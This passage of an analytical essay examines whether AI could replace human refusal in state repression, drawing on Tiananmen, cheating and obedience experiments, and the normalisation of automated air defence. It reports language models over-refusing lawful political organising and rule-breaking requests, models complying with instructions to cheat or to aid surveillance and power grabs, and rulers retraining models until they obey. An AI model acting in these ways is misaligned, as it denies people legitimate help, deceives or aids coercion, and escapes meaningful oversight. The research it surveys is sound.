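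Refusal did not stop the military crackdown in Beijing in 1989. In May, Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in and around Tiananmen Square. Several retired generals signed a letter against using the army, and crowds blocked the first troops who tried to enter the city. But the leadership replaced Xu, who later went to prison, and brought in units from several parts of the country. On the night of 3 June, troops including the 38th Group Army shot their way to the square. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to several thousand.

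Refusal stops a crackdown when the ruler runs out of willing people before the protesters give up. The main difference between Moscow and Beijing was how easily the rulers could replace those who refused. The Moscow plotters depended on a few units, whose officers could obey Yeltsin instead. China's leaders had removed their main internal opponent, the party leader Zhao Ziyang, and could draw replacements from a very large army.

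The Beijing case shows that human refusal was never a dependable check, so there is less to lose than the four steps suggest. But China's leaders overcame refusal by finding substitutes for those who refused, and AI could supply many more. Counting refusals also understates how much the possibility of refusal matters, since a ruler who expects his soldiers to disobey may never give the order.

### Would machines obey?

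Experiments on cheating offer the clearest comparison between people and machines. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked 390 Americans to write instructions for an agent who would report the results of ten die rolls. Writers earned one cent for each point reported, so an honest report of the rolls they saw would earn 35 cents and a report of ten sixes would earn 60. The researchers then gave the instructions to 975 people and to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The human agents did not know whether the writer had written them for a person or a machine, and they earned a bonus for doing what the writer wanted.

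In a second experiment, the agents reported income on which the writer owed a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the research, gives these figures for instructions to cheat as much as possible:

| Task | People who complied | GPT-4's compliance |
|---|---|---|
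| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

Köbis and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, and all usually cheated when told to. Warnings helped, but in the die-roll task a general reminder about fairness changed the usual behaviour of only the oldest model, GPT-4. An explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the instructions, worked on all four models.

The stakes were a few cents, so the experiments do not show that a machine would fire on a crowd. The human agents lost only a small bonus if they refused, whereas soldiers can go to prison. People under heavier pressure have done worse. In Stanley Milgram's best-known obedience experiment, published in 1963, 26 of 40 people gave a stranger what they believed were the strongest available electric shocks. *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (Pihlakas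 and Dagohoy, 2026) reports the result stated in its title after testing 11 models.

Köbis and colleagues also found that people were less honest when they could delegate to a machine. When participants reported their own die rolls, 95 percent were honest. When they could instead set a machine's goal on a dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", only about 15 percent chose full accuracy. The dial let them get a dishonest result without asking for one. A minister who would never order the police to beat protesters might likewise find it easy to tell a system to keep unrest to a minimum. That is a guess based on a laboratory game, but it suggests that machines could weaken leaders' inhibitions about ordering coercion, as well as replace the people who carry it out.

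Tests from 2026 use requests much closer to repression. In March, *The Dictatorship Eval*, by the political scientist Andrew Hall, tested five leading models on 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian governments. Claude and ChatGPT resisted every direct request and Gemini resisted most, while Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80 percent. The models generally resisted less when the request was less open about its purpose. In the hardest tests, all five complied with almost everything.

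In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain and Vincent (2026) found that ChatGPT gave substantial help with 33 of 55 surveillance requests written in plain language. They warn that the rate applies to the requests they chose, not to the model in general. Some requests, such as setting up face recognition across several cameras, could also have been ordinary technical jobs.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, put 576 requests about gaining or removing power to 24 models, half American and half Chinese. On average, the models refused 3.1 percent of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5 percent of requests to take power away from somebody without gaining any, and 23.6 percent of requests to take somebody's power for oneself. Refusals of this last kind of request rose from 13.8 percent when the loser was an individual to 41.3 percent when it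 was a whole society, but the models still gave some help with most requests to take power from a society.

Some of those requests did not deserve refusal. Taking power from somebody can mean winning a promotion over a rival, and the test left out the user's intended methods. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have changed some answers.

All these tests used models roughly as the public gets them. A government can request a different model, as the Pentagon did in a draft request for "minimal refusal rates", or retrain one that anyone can download and run. Public tests therefore show the defaults that developers have built in, and give only indirect evidence about the models an army or secret police force would have.

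### When refusal helps the ruler

A model's refusals limit a ruler's power only if it refuses the ruler, and it can also refuse his opponents. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, changing only the names of the cities and the government. The Chinese-developed models refused more often when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or invented country. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than with expressing an opinion, even when the organisers supported the government. Earlier research found that Chinese social media censorship similarly targets collective action more than criticism.

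Western models have a milder form of the problem. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), by the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its content decisions, covers models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The board found that models were more than twice as likely to refuse to write critical material when the target was a restrictive leader or government, according to the Associated Press account in Slashdot's *New Free Speech Concern*. People living under restrictive governments may therefore get less help criticizing their leaders than people in democracies do.

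Models also tend to defend rules regardless of who made them. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested 18 versions of models on requests for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority, or that had a justified exception. The models refused 75.4 percent of these requests. In 57.5 percent of all cases, they discussed the reasons against the rule but still declined to help. A soldier who behaved like this might refuse to join a coup but would enforce the new government's decrees once they were law.

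### Machines with owners, suppliers and laws

An army in which machines did the shooting would still depend on people, though different ones. Drones need mechanics, data centres need electricity, and few companies can make the most advanced chips. Someone who maintains a thousand drones may have more power to stop a crackdown than any single soldier.

But these people are less well placed to refuse than soldiers. A soldier receives the order while looking at the crowd, whereas a technician may have finished his work weeks earlier without knowing what the ruler would use it for. If a foreign supplier cuts off spare parts, that may take months to have any effect. The ruler could also use the wages of 100,000 soldiers to pay 1,000 technicians a hundred times as much each. He can also try to remove their leverage in advance. President Trump's June 2026 order against relying on military systems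 that a supplier can switch off is a sensible precaution against unreliable companies, but it would work equally well against a company that objected to an illegal order.

Forethought expects AI would eventually do the maintenance as well. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. The estimate assumes the robots can do the work, but matching people at every physical task would require major technical progress. Until then, a ruler could probably rely on far fewer people but would still need some.

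Developers could also build machines that obey the law before they obey any leader. Forethought recommends this and expects public pressure for it, especially in armies and governments. Such a system would refuse to arrest a parliament or to help hide a secret loyalty in its successor. But a coup often begins with a dispute over what the law is. If a president declares an emergency and a court strikes it down, the machine needs a rule for deciding which of them to follow. Today's military systems don't need such a rule because they follow instructions and their human operators judge what is legal.

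AI that obeys the law protects people against a ruler who breaks it, but not against one who controls the legislature and the courts, because the law itself can be bad. East Germany's border law allowed guards to shoot at people trying to escape in many circumstances, and after reunification German courts convicted some of the guards for these shootings. A machine that strictly followed the law in force in 1985 might have fired when a reluctant guard would have aimed to miss.

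A well-designed machine might refuse more reliably than a frightened conscript. It would not panic, take revenge for a dead comrade, or fear prison, as General Xu had reason to. Whether this helps depends on how many units the ruler needs. Suppose he has 100 battalions, each with an independent 30 percent chance of refusing to fire on protesters. He can expect about 70 to obey, so he will almost certainly fail if he needs 90 and almost certainly succeed if he needs only 10.

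Now suppose robots replace the soldiers and all run the same model, which has a 30 percent chance of refusing. Either every battalion obeys or none does, so the ruler has a 70 percent chance of success whether he needs 90 battalions or 10. On these invented numbers, the robots are a weaker check than soldiers when a crackdown needs most of the army, but a stronger one when a few battalions are enough.

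But the ruler can also test in advance whether a machine will obey. He can put a copy of the model through a simulated crackdown and, if it refuses, order his engineers to retrain it and test it again. He cannot do this with soldiers, who may not know themselves what they would do. In Leipzig and Moscow, much of the rulers' trouble came from not knowing who would obey.

Machine refusal therefore limits a ruler only if he cannot retrain the machines on his own authority. Some of Forethought's other proposals would help. Governments would buy military AI from several independent suppliers, so that altering one model would not compromise them all, and no single person would command enough of these systems to carry out a coup. Independent auditors would look for hidden loyalties. All of this depends on people willing to refuse a leader who wants exceptions, but they could refuse years before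 a crisis and from the safety of an office.

### States that no longer need their citizens

People might lose their influence over governments without a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government has a reason to build schools if it wants a productive economy, and to extend political rights if it needs a motivated army. If AI did most of the work and most tax revenue came from its owners' profits, those reasons would weaken. Elections might continue, but a government would lose less by ignoring voters.

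The main example is the rentier state, a country whose government relies on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on taxes. Such governments can use the money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, which suggests that this kind of income does more damage where institutions are already weak.

The history of armies offers a partial test. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) uses figures on the size and recruitment of thirteen great powers' armies between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, an army had to carry its food or take it from the surrounding land, so an army of several million men would have starved. Railways let states feed armies that large, and the telegraph helped them command them. Armies grew substantially after 1859, when France first made major military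 use of railways, and shrank after 1970, as guided missiles let states strike from a distance with fewer soldiers. The French Revolution made little difference across the thirteen countries, although historians often credit it with inventing the mass army.

The researchers also found that countries with more railway track mobilised more of their people, while countries with cruise missiles mobilised fewer. They are more confident in the railway finding because they have evidence that governments seldom built track in anticipation of war. They have no similar evidence that missiles caused armies to shrink.

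Onorato and colleagues give good evidence that technology can change how many people a state needs for war, but they did not measure whether governments gave citizens more rights when they needed more soldiers, or took rights away when they needed fewer. They cite research that links mass warfare to progressive taxes, lower top incomes and the welfare state, but none of these is political freedom. Stalin and Hitler both had enormous conscript armies. While the great powers' armies were shrinking after 1970, dictatorships in Spain, South Korea, Taiwan and much of eastern Europe gave way to elected governments.

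The record shows that a state can lose much of its need for soldiers without taking back its citizens' rights. It does not refute Kulveit and colleagues, because those governments still needed their citizens' labour and taxes. Kulveit and colleagues' prediction is about a state that no longer needs its people for anything important, and no historical case comes close to that.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the theory leaves out conflict. In his reading, every feedback loop in it makes the danger worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. But people form movements and demand new laws, sometimes because a prediction has alarmed them. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and organise, and answer that losses in one area weaken the defence of another, as when companies that profit from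 replacing workers spend the money lobbying against limits.

Jedlička's objection is strongest early on, while governments still need workers who can strike and soldiers who can refuse. Citizens who expected to lose this leverage would have good reason to use it then, for example to demand a law against police robots before the police had bought many. But they would have to act when the robots had harmed hardly anyone.

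## How does a disputed use become ordinary?

A government can win acceptance for a coercive use of AI by arguing for it openly or by continuing it until people stop objecting. Scholars of international relations know more about open argument, but critics of military AI worry more about people getting used to the practice. Some of the best explanations of how that happens come from outside politics, including a study of the space shuttle and experiments on obedience.

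### Norms that campaigners make

Finnemore and Sikkink's 1998 article describes the life cycle of a norm. First, campaigners called norm entrepreneurs, such as Red Cross co-founder Henry Dunant, try to persuade governments to accept a new standard, usually through an organisation that gives them a platform. If enough governments agree, others join in a cascade, largely to look respectable. Finally, officials write the norm into law and professional training, and people follow it out of habit.

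Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that a norm cascade seldom begins before about a third of states have adopted the norm, though it also matters which states they are. By May 1997, about 60 governments, roughly a third of the total, supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines. More than 120 signed the treaty that December.

The life cycle explains how governments came to condemn landmines, but not how they had come to accept them. Nobody had to campaign for the idea that a respectable army could lay them. *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (Ruigrok, 2026) points out that armies can use a weapon for decades before diplomats discuss it, and gives landmines as an example.

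### Norms that practice makes

Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, argue that norms also emerge from practices, or patterned actions in a social context. For autonomous weapons, these practices include designing, testing and deploying them, and training people to use them. They distinguish fundamental norms, such as human rights, from procedural norms, such as efficiency or obedience to orders, which concern what works or is proper inside an organisation. They think that procedures can change what fundamental norms mean, not just put them into effect as scholars usually assume.

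In Bode and Huelss's account, an army first adopts a way of using a weapon because it is useful. Repetition makes it standard practice, and other armies copy it to avoid falling behind. The public may then come to see what is efficient as right, especially when it protects the country's own soldiers. By the time diplomats debate a phrase such as "human control", years of use have already given it a meaning. In an essay for E-International Relations, Bode and Huelss say their argument is less about the novelty of autonomy than about how practices that compromise human control "become accepted".

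Finnemore and Sikkink also include habit, but at the end of the process, after governments have openly agreed, whereas Bode and Huelss put it at the beginning. Landmines suggest that both accounts can be true of the same weapon at different times.

Ingvild Bode later led AutoNorms, a European research project that studied military practices in China, Japan, Russia and the United States. Her team could not watch Russian or Chinese exercises. According to Ruigrok, the team read manufacturers' brochures, compared military systems with civilian ones, and talked to diplomats on the sidelines of United Nations meetings. Bode found that major failures often made people more open about how a system worked. The best evidence about operators therefore comes from those failures, which makes it hard to know what happens on an ordinary day.

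### Small departures from the rules

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how an organisation can come to accept a danger that its own standards rule out. Her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, reconstructs the decisions that led NASA to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was never supposed to damage them. In 1981, after the shuttle's second flight, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They studied it, concluded that the seal still had a margin of safety, and formally accepted the risk. The next flights came back safely, which seemed to confirm their judgement. When later flights returned with worse damage, the engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted, not with the original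 standard, which allowed no damage.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The engineers followed procedure and recorded each decision, so it could happen without anyone being reckless. On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather could stop the rings from sealing. Managers wanted proof that launching was unsafe, which the engineers did not have enough data to provide. By then the objectors had to justify themselves, which is one of the four signs of normalisation.

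The same thing could happen in a military unit. Suppose its rules require two independent checks of every target a system recommends, and on a busy night the staff make only one. If nothing seems to go wrong, one check may become usual. NASA's engineers could examine the rings after each flight, but a targeting unit may never find out that it killed the wrong person, so a lack of known errors would be even weaker evidence that one check is enough.

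### New purposes and lasting emergencies

Function creep is the extension of a system to purposes for which nobody approved it. In *The Concept of Function Creep* (2021), the Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops defines it more narrowly as a change in what a data-processing system properly does that transforms the system imperceptibly, and that people could therefore reasonably contest. An example would be police searching toll-camera records for stolen cars and then moving on to protesters, with each step seeming too small to need a decision. If a parliament had debated the search for stolen cars and voted to allow it, that extension wouldn't be function creep, though it may be unwise.

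Emergencies work differently, because everyone notices the change and expects it to be temporary. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs described a ratchet, in which a government expands during a crisis and then shrinks only part of the way back. New agencies defend their powers, and people who have lived with those powers find them less alarming. The legal scholar Oren Gross argued in *Chaos and Rules* (2003) that people come to judge each new emergency power against the last one rather than against ordinary law.

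Britain's detention powers fit both accounts. In November 1974, eight days after bombs in Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, Parliament let police hold terrorism suspects for up to seven days without charge. The act was called "temporary provisions", but Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until it passed a permanent law in 2000. Parliament then raised the limit to 14 days and later to 28. In 2011 the limit fell back to 14 days, still twice the original. Some emergency measures do end completely. Britain abolished its wartime identity cards in 1952, after judges criticised the police for routinely demanding them.

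### Distance, euphemism and divided responsibility

In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), the psychologist Albert Bandura listed ways that people who think of themselves as decent avoid the guilt that would normally keep them from doing harm. For example, they give the act a harmless name, or they do only one part of a job that somebody else completes. Avoiding guilt is also easier when they can't see the victim.

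Milgram's obedience experiments give some idea of how much obedience depends on distance from the victim and division of the task. In the best-known version, the victim was in another room, and 26 of 40 participants gave the strongest shocks. When he sat in the same room, 16 did, and when participants had to force his hand onto a metal plate, 12 did. In another version, somebody else gave the shocks while the participant did a supporting task, and 37 of 40 continued to the end. An analyst who approves a name on a screen and leaves the strike to a pilot is in a similar position.

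These experiments lasted about an hour, so they show that distance immediately makes it easier to harm people, but not that people get used to doing so over years. Moral disengagement also explains staff behaviour better than public attitudes, although both groups can be exposed to euphemisms.

### Lock-in

The economist Brian Arthur showed in 1989 that a technology can win a market without being the best, because each new user makes it more attractive to the next. Something similar can happen inside a government when it buys a system, trains people to use it, and rewrites its procedures to suit it. After a few years, replacing the system means paying for all that again.

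Suppose a surveillance platform costs $10 million a year to run, and a better alternative would cost $8 million a year plus $15 million to install. Switching would pay for itself after seven and a half years. A minister who expects to be in office for four years has no financial reason to switch, even if she dislikes the platform.

Lock-in can therefore keep a practice going without making anyone approve of it. An institution can also be locked into a practice without being locked into a particular supplier. When the Pentagon dropped Anthropic's models, for example, it kept its Maven targeting system.

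Because all these processes can produce the same visible result, an AI system in routine use, an observer needs more specific evidence to tell them apart:

| Process | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Practice makes a norm | Acceptance follows use, and officials cite existing systems as precedents | Acceptance comes first, or disputes continue however common the use is |
| Normalisation of deviance | Staff judge each breach against the last one | Staff restore the original rule after a breach |
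| Function creep | New purposes appear without a new decision | A legislature or court examines each new purpose |
| Emergency ratchet | Powers outlive the crisis and become the baseline for the next | Powers expire on time |
| Moral disengagement | Staff cause more harm when they are remote or share the task | Distance and shared tasks make no difference |
| Lock-in | Officials keep a system they think is worse because replacing it costs too much | Officials readily drop systems that disappoint them |

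### How norms decay

Practice can also destroy a norm that governments have publicly agreed to. Bode and Huelss (2017) cite submarine warfare in the Second World War. Under a 1936 protocol, a submarine could not normally sink a merchant ship until the people on board were safe. Dozens of states accepted it, including Germany, Britain and the United States. German submarines were sinking merchant ships without warning soon after the war began, and the US Navy ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of the raid on Pearl Harbor.

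After the war, the judges at Nuremberg found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the protocol. But they did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because the American navy had fought the same way in the Pacific. The rule remained in law, but the states that had agreed to it no longer punished violations, because they had committed the same ones. People can easily mistake such a norm for an effective one, since nobody has repealed it.

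### Ten governments and one threshold

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 article *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* gives a reason for caution about calling the spread of coercive uses of AI inevitable, as people who expect it often do. In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must join in before that person does.

Suppose ten governments are deciding whether to adopt a disputed use of AI. Each has a threshold, the number of other governments that must adopt before it will, and the thresholds run from 0 to 9, with one government at each. The government with a threshold of 0 adopts regardless of what the others do. That adopter is enough for the government with a threshold of 1, the two together are enough for the government with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten have adopted.

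Suppose one government's threshold rises from 1 to 2, perhaps because a court in that country has ruled against a similar system. The government with a threshold of 0 still adopts, but every other government is waiting for at least two adopters, so adoption stops at one. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, and nine of the ten governments have the same preferences as before.

| Thresholds | Governments that adopt |
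|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| 0, **2**, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, **6**, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 5 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 10 |
| 0, 0, 1, **2**, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 10 |

All ten governments adopt in one case and only one adopts in the other, though the two groups are almost identical. The number of adopters therefore doesn't show whether spread was inevitable or whether the holdouts had strong objections. Spread is less fragile in the last two rows, where two governments go first regardless of what others do and the rest need few examples, so one more reluctant government changes nothing. We could call spread inevitable only if we knew that real governments resemble the ones in those rows, and real governments' thresholds are very hard to observe.

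The model gives every government equal weight, although an American decision probably influences more countries than a Belgian one. It also assumes that governments know what the others have done. Secrecy may slow a system's spread by hiding early adopters, while a manufacturer may speed it up by exaggerating its sales.

### Air defence, where machines have chosen targets for decades

The most detailed argument that practice creates norms comes from a study of air defence systems, which detect incoming aircraft and missiles and shoot them down. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogued 28 systems that at least 60 states have operated, and examined five incidents in which such systems shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. Most of these systems follow programmed rules and do not learn from data, but their operators, like people who work with newer AI, have very little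 time to disagree with a target the system proposes.

In the Second World War, gunners tracked enemy aircraft by hand, though the US Navy's Mark 14 gunsight calculated how far ahead of the plane they should aim. Faster aircraft and missiles left less time to decide. In 1967 Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat*, and navies began to look for weapons that could react faster than a sailor. One result was the American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service around 1980. Once the crew sets it to automatic mode, it can find, track and fire at a missile without further orders. By 2017 its makers had produced more than 850 for over 20 states. Several comparable systems take about six seconds from detecting a target to firing.

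Most air defence systems also have a manual mode, in which the operator decides what to attack. In automatic mode the operator either approves the machine's choice or has a short time to veto it. Bode and Watts point out that approval and veto become much the same thing when there are only seconds to decide. Successive software updates gave the machine more of the work of classifying and ranking targets. The operator's job became smaller but harder. He might have little to do for hours, and then have to judge almost at once whether a system he did not fully understand had made a mistake.

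| Incident | Weapon | Deaths | What is known about automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | American Aegis | 290 | The crew misread a correct display |
| British Tornado and US Navy F-18, 2003 | American Patriot | 3 | The software misclassified the aircraft |
| Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, 2014 | Russian-made Buk | 298 | Nobody has established the operating mode |
| Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, 2020 | Iranian Tor-M1 | 176 | The crew was probably using manual mode |

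The Patriot incidents support the argument best. During the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado after its software classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. A British inquiry found that the software's criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, although the crew needed to worry only about Iraq's. About a week later, Patriots shot down an American F-18. These mistakes were two of the system's 11 engagements in the campaign.

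The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and the army had trained them to trust the system. The officer who decided was 22 and had just finished training. After the 1991 Gulf War, the army was so confident in Patriot's automatic mode that it gave crews less training and experience. According to official figures, Patriot destroyed 79 percent of the Scud missiles that Iraq fired at Saudi Arabia in that war, but a congressional report put its overall success rate at under 9 percent.

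The army also knew from many failures in exercises that Patriot's system for recognising friendly aircraft worked badly. A Pentagon advisory board said that it "remains puzzled" why nobody had pushed through a proper fix. This looks very like Vaughan's normalisation of deviance, because a known fault recurred for years without causing a disaster and people came to accept it.

The case of Iran Air Flight 655 is more ambiguous. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats, mistook the airliner for a fighter and shot it down. The decision to fire came four minutes after the plane first appeared on radar. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed that the plane was climbing, but the crew told the captain that it was descending. Aegis had also changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. A nearby frigate,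 USS *Sides*, had the same radar data but no Aegis system, and its captain decided that the plane was not behaving like a combat aircraft.

Bode and Watts attribute the disaster to the complexity of the interaction between crew and machine. That complexity probably contributed, but the crew was also frightened and under fire. Their superiors had loosened the rules on using force after an Iraqi aircraft killed 37 sailors on another American ship the year before. The crew might have made a similar mistake with simpler equipment.

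The incidents of 2014 and 2020 are weak evidence about automation, because the Buk's mode is unknown and the Tor-M1's was probably manual. In 1983, a Soviet fighter pilot shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 after following it and seeing its lights, killing all 269 people on board. Bode and Watts also mention this as a similar case, but the pilot had far more direct control than a Patriot crew. The incidents show how people fail when they supervise machines, but they cannot show that automation made such mistakes more common without a comparable record for weapons under direct human control.

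### How governments described the result

In 2014, Lord Astor told the British Parliament that a human authorised every release of weapons in British operations. He made an exception for a few defensive systems such as Phalanx, which he said could find their own targets but still needed a person to authorise them to fire. In the United States, a 1987 law requires an "affirmative human decision" before ballistic missile defences use lethal force, but nobody has ever defined the phrase. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for many years, wrote that the requirement can mean little more than "having a warm body" at the controls.

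In 2020, even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons, wrote that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to fall within the bounds of meaningful human control. It reasoned that they operate within tight limits, target munitions rather than people, and let a human override them.

Automated air defence shows all four signs of normalisation. About 89 states operate air defence systems, critics have to explain why such familiar weapons are a problem, and law and doctrine accommodate them. The systems also stayed in use after failures, with some changes. The US Navy redesigned the Aegis displays, and after 2003 Patriot crews had to get specific permission from an air force authority before firing. But Bode and Watts found no fundamental reconsideration of whether to keep adding automation.

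### Did practice make the norm?

People accept automated air defence, but that does not prove that using it led them to accept it. The campaigners gave quite good reasons for accepting it. When a missile is six seconds away, the only alternative to an automatic gun may be no defence. People who accept Phalanx on those grounds need not accept a system that picks a human being from a list. Supporting the theory of practice would require evidence that the lower standard for one kind of weapon is later applied to others.

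Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, argues that acceptance of reduced human control spreads from one kind of system to another. She finds reduced human control in air defence, loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) and decision-support systems, and concludes that states have come to treat it as appropriate without intending to. But time pressure and automation bias would weaken human control in all three even if none had served as a precedent for the others. The evidence for spread would be stronger if officials had defended new systems by citing older air defence systems such as Phalanx or Patriot.

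One of Bode's own examples suggests that the norm of human control still has some force. The Turkish company STM used to advertise its Kargu-2 drone as having both autonomous and manual modes. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used the drone to attack fighters autonomously. STM then said that an operator fully performed the drone's missions. It would have had little reason to say this if nobody objected to weapons that attack on their own. Bode could reply that the statement is easy for STM to make, because hardly anyone asks how much the operator does. Her claim is about how little control now counts as enough, and that standard can fall while companies still endorse human control in public.

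Practice can also follow norms. Bode and Huelss acknowledge that armed forces value control, and that the American military has cancelled several autonomous weapons programmes after spending heavily on them. The rule that Patriot crews must get permission came from an older norm that an army should not shoot down its own side's aircraft. Bode's team has also tried to use practice to strengthen human control. *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025) sets out proposals that the team drew from surveys and interviews with experts. They include interfaces that show users when a system is not working as planned, and reviews after use that can lead to the system being retired. Bode and several colleagues (2023) argued that states could still create legal norms on autonomous weapons if one state, or a group of them, took the lead outside the UN forum where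 talks had stalled.

The theory risks fitting every outcome if practice can either weaken or strengthen human control. Bode describes social norms as often implicit, unwritten and rarely discussed in public. A researcher could then read both silence and open approval as acceptance of a norm, and treat protest as a reaction to the norm that proves it exists.

To test whether using a system makes it accepted, researchers should choose their indicators before looking at the evidence. They could select a group of countries, record when each began to use a system, and note for every year before and after that date whether officials gave reasons for the use, whether anyone penalised them for it, and whether they cited older systems as precedents. If use leads to acceptance, justifications should become rarer after use begins, and the decline should be greater in countries that use the system than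 in those that don't. If justifications decline everywhere at the same rate, something else is probably responsible, such as news coverage or a public campaign. If they decline before a country adopts the system, acceptance came before use.

Bode and Watts did not make this kind of comparison, and secrecy would make it difficult, though parliamentary answers and budget documents are often public. Bode described a broader worry to Ruigrok, that accepting less human control in war will make people accept less of it in policing, welfare and employment. A similar comparison could test this, but researchers would need to find police chiefs or welfare officials who defended their own systems by pointing to what armies already do.

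## What became of earlier weapons and methods of control?

A list of disputed practices that became ordinary proves little, because whoever compiles it is looking for practices that spread. Besides air defence, a critic who expects this pattern to continue could list the bombing of cities, killing by drone, torture after 2001, and colonial policing methods that governments later used at home. That list leaves out poison gas, which the main powers of the Second World War stockpiled but did not use on each other's troops, and lasers designed to blind soldiers, which states banned before they became common.

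Armies drop many weapons because they work badly, and optimists can mistake this for the effect of a norm. But some of the most effective norms may leave no record, because an engineer who expects ministers to reject an idea may never propose it. The most useful cases to compare are practices that armies had some reason to want and many people condemned, but that had different outcomes.

### Three limits in one war

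In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, the political scientist Jeffrey Legro (1994) studied three methods that governments had singled out as inhumane between the wars: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and poison gas. In 1939 Britain and Germany wanted to avoid all three, although each method promised some military advantage. The limit on submarine attacks collapsed soon after the fighting began, and the limit on bombing within about a year. The limit on gas held on the battlefield between the two countries until the end of the war, but Germany used gas in its death camps to murder millions of people, most of them Jews.

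Treaties do not explain why some limits held and others failed. Both navies had written the 1936 rules on submarines into their own orders, yet those rules failed first. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the first use of gas, and that limit held. Governments never concluded a treaty on bombing.

Legro finds a better clue in the mistakes each side made. On the day Britain entered the war, the commander of a German submarine misjudged the status of the British liner *Athenia* and sank her, killing more than 100 people. A week later a British submarine sank another British submarine by mistake. The German navy had prepared to attack merchant ships, while the British had prepared to hunt submarines. In December 1939 the British submarine *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* 2,000 yards away. The *Salmon*'s captain surfaced and ordered the liner to stop for a search, as the law required,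 but a German aircraft drove him off. The *Bremen* was serving as a troopship, so he could lawfully have torpedoed her without warning.

### From Roosevelt's appeal to the burning of Tokyo

On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, US President Franklin Roosevelt asked five governments to promise never to bomb civilian populations or unfortified cities, provided their opponents did the same (Roosevelt, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, 1939). He called such bombing "inhuman barbarism". Hitler said the same day that he had told his air force to attack only military objectives. Within two weeks, his headquarters announced that German forces would bombard open towns in Poland (The Spectator, *News of the Week*, 1939). Roosevelt wrote that the reports had deeply shocked him (*Message to the President of Poland on Bombing of Civilians*).

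Britain and Germany still spared each other's cities that winter. The limit between them broke down in stages:

- On the night of 11 May 1940, British bombers attacked Mönchengladbach, possibly by accident.
- On 14 May, German bombers killed about 1,000 people in Rotterdam. According to Boston Review, commanders had cancelled the raid but the crews never got the message. Britain approved a bombing offensive against Germany the next day.
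- On 24 August, twelve German bombers missed their targets east of London and hit the capital, killing four people. Churchill sent about 100 bombers to Berlin in reply.
- On 7 September, more than 300 German bombers attacked London.

Death tolls then rose enormously. German bombers killed over 560 people in Coventry in one November night, according to *The Blitz Companion*. History Hit's *10 Facts About the Blitz and the Bombing of Germany* says the whole Blitz, which ended in May 1941, killed about 40,000 civilians. It dates the first British raid on a concentrated civilian population to 16 December 1940, at Mannheim. In early 1942 the British made the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, their main target. Boston Review gives at least 45,000 deaths for the raids on Hamburg in July 1943, though many later estimates are nearer 37,000. City authorities estimated that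 the bombing of Dresden in February 1945 killed up to 25,000 people, according to Wikipedia's *Bombing of Dresden*, while the German government ordered newspapers to print a false figure of 200,000.

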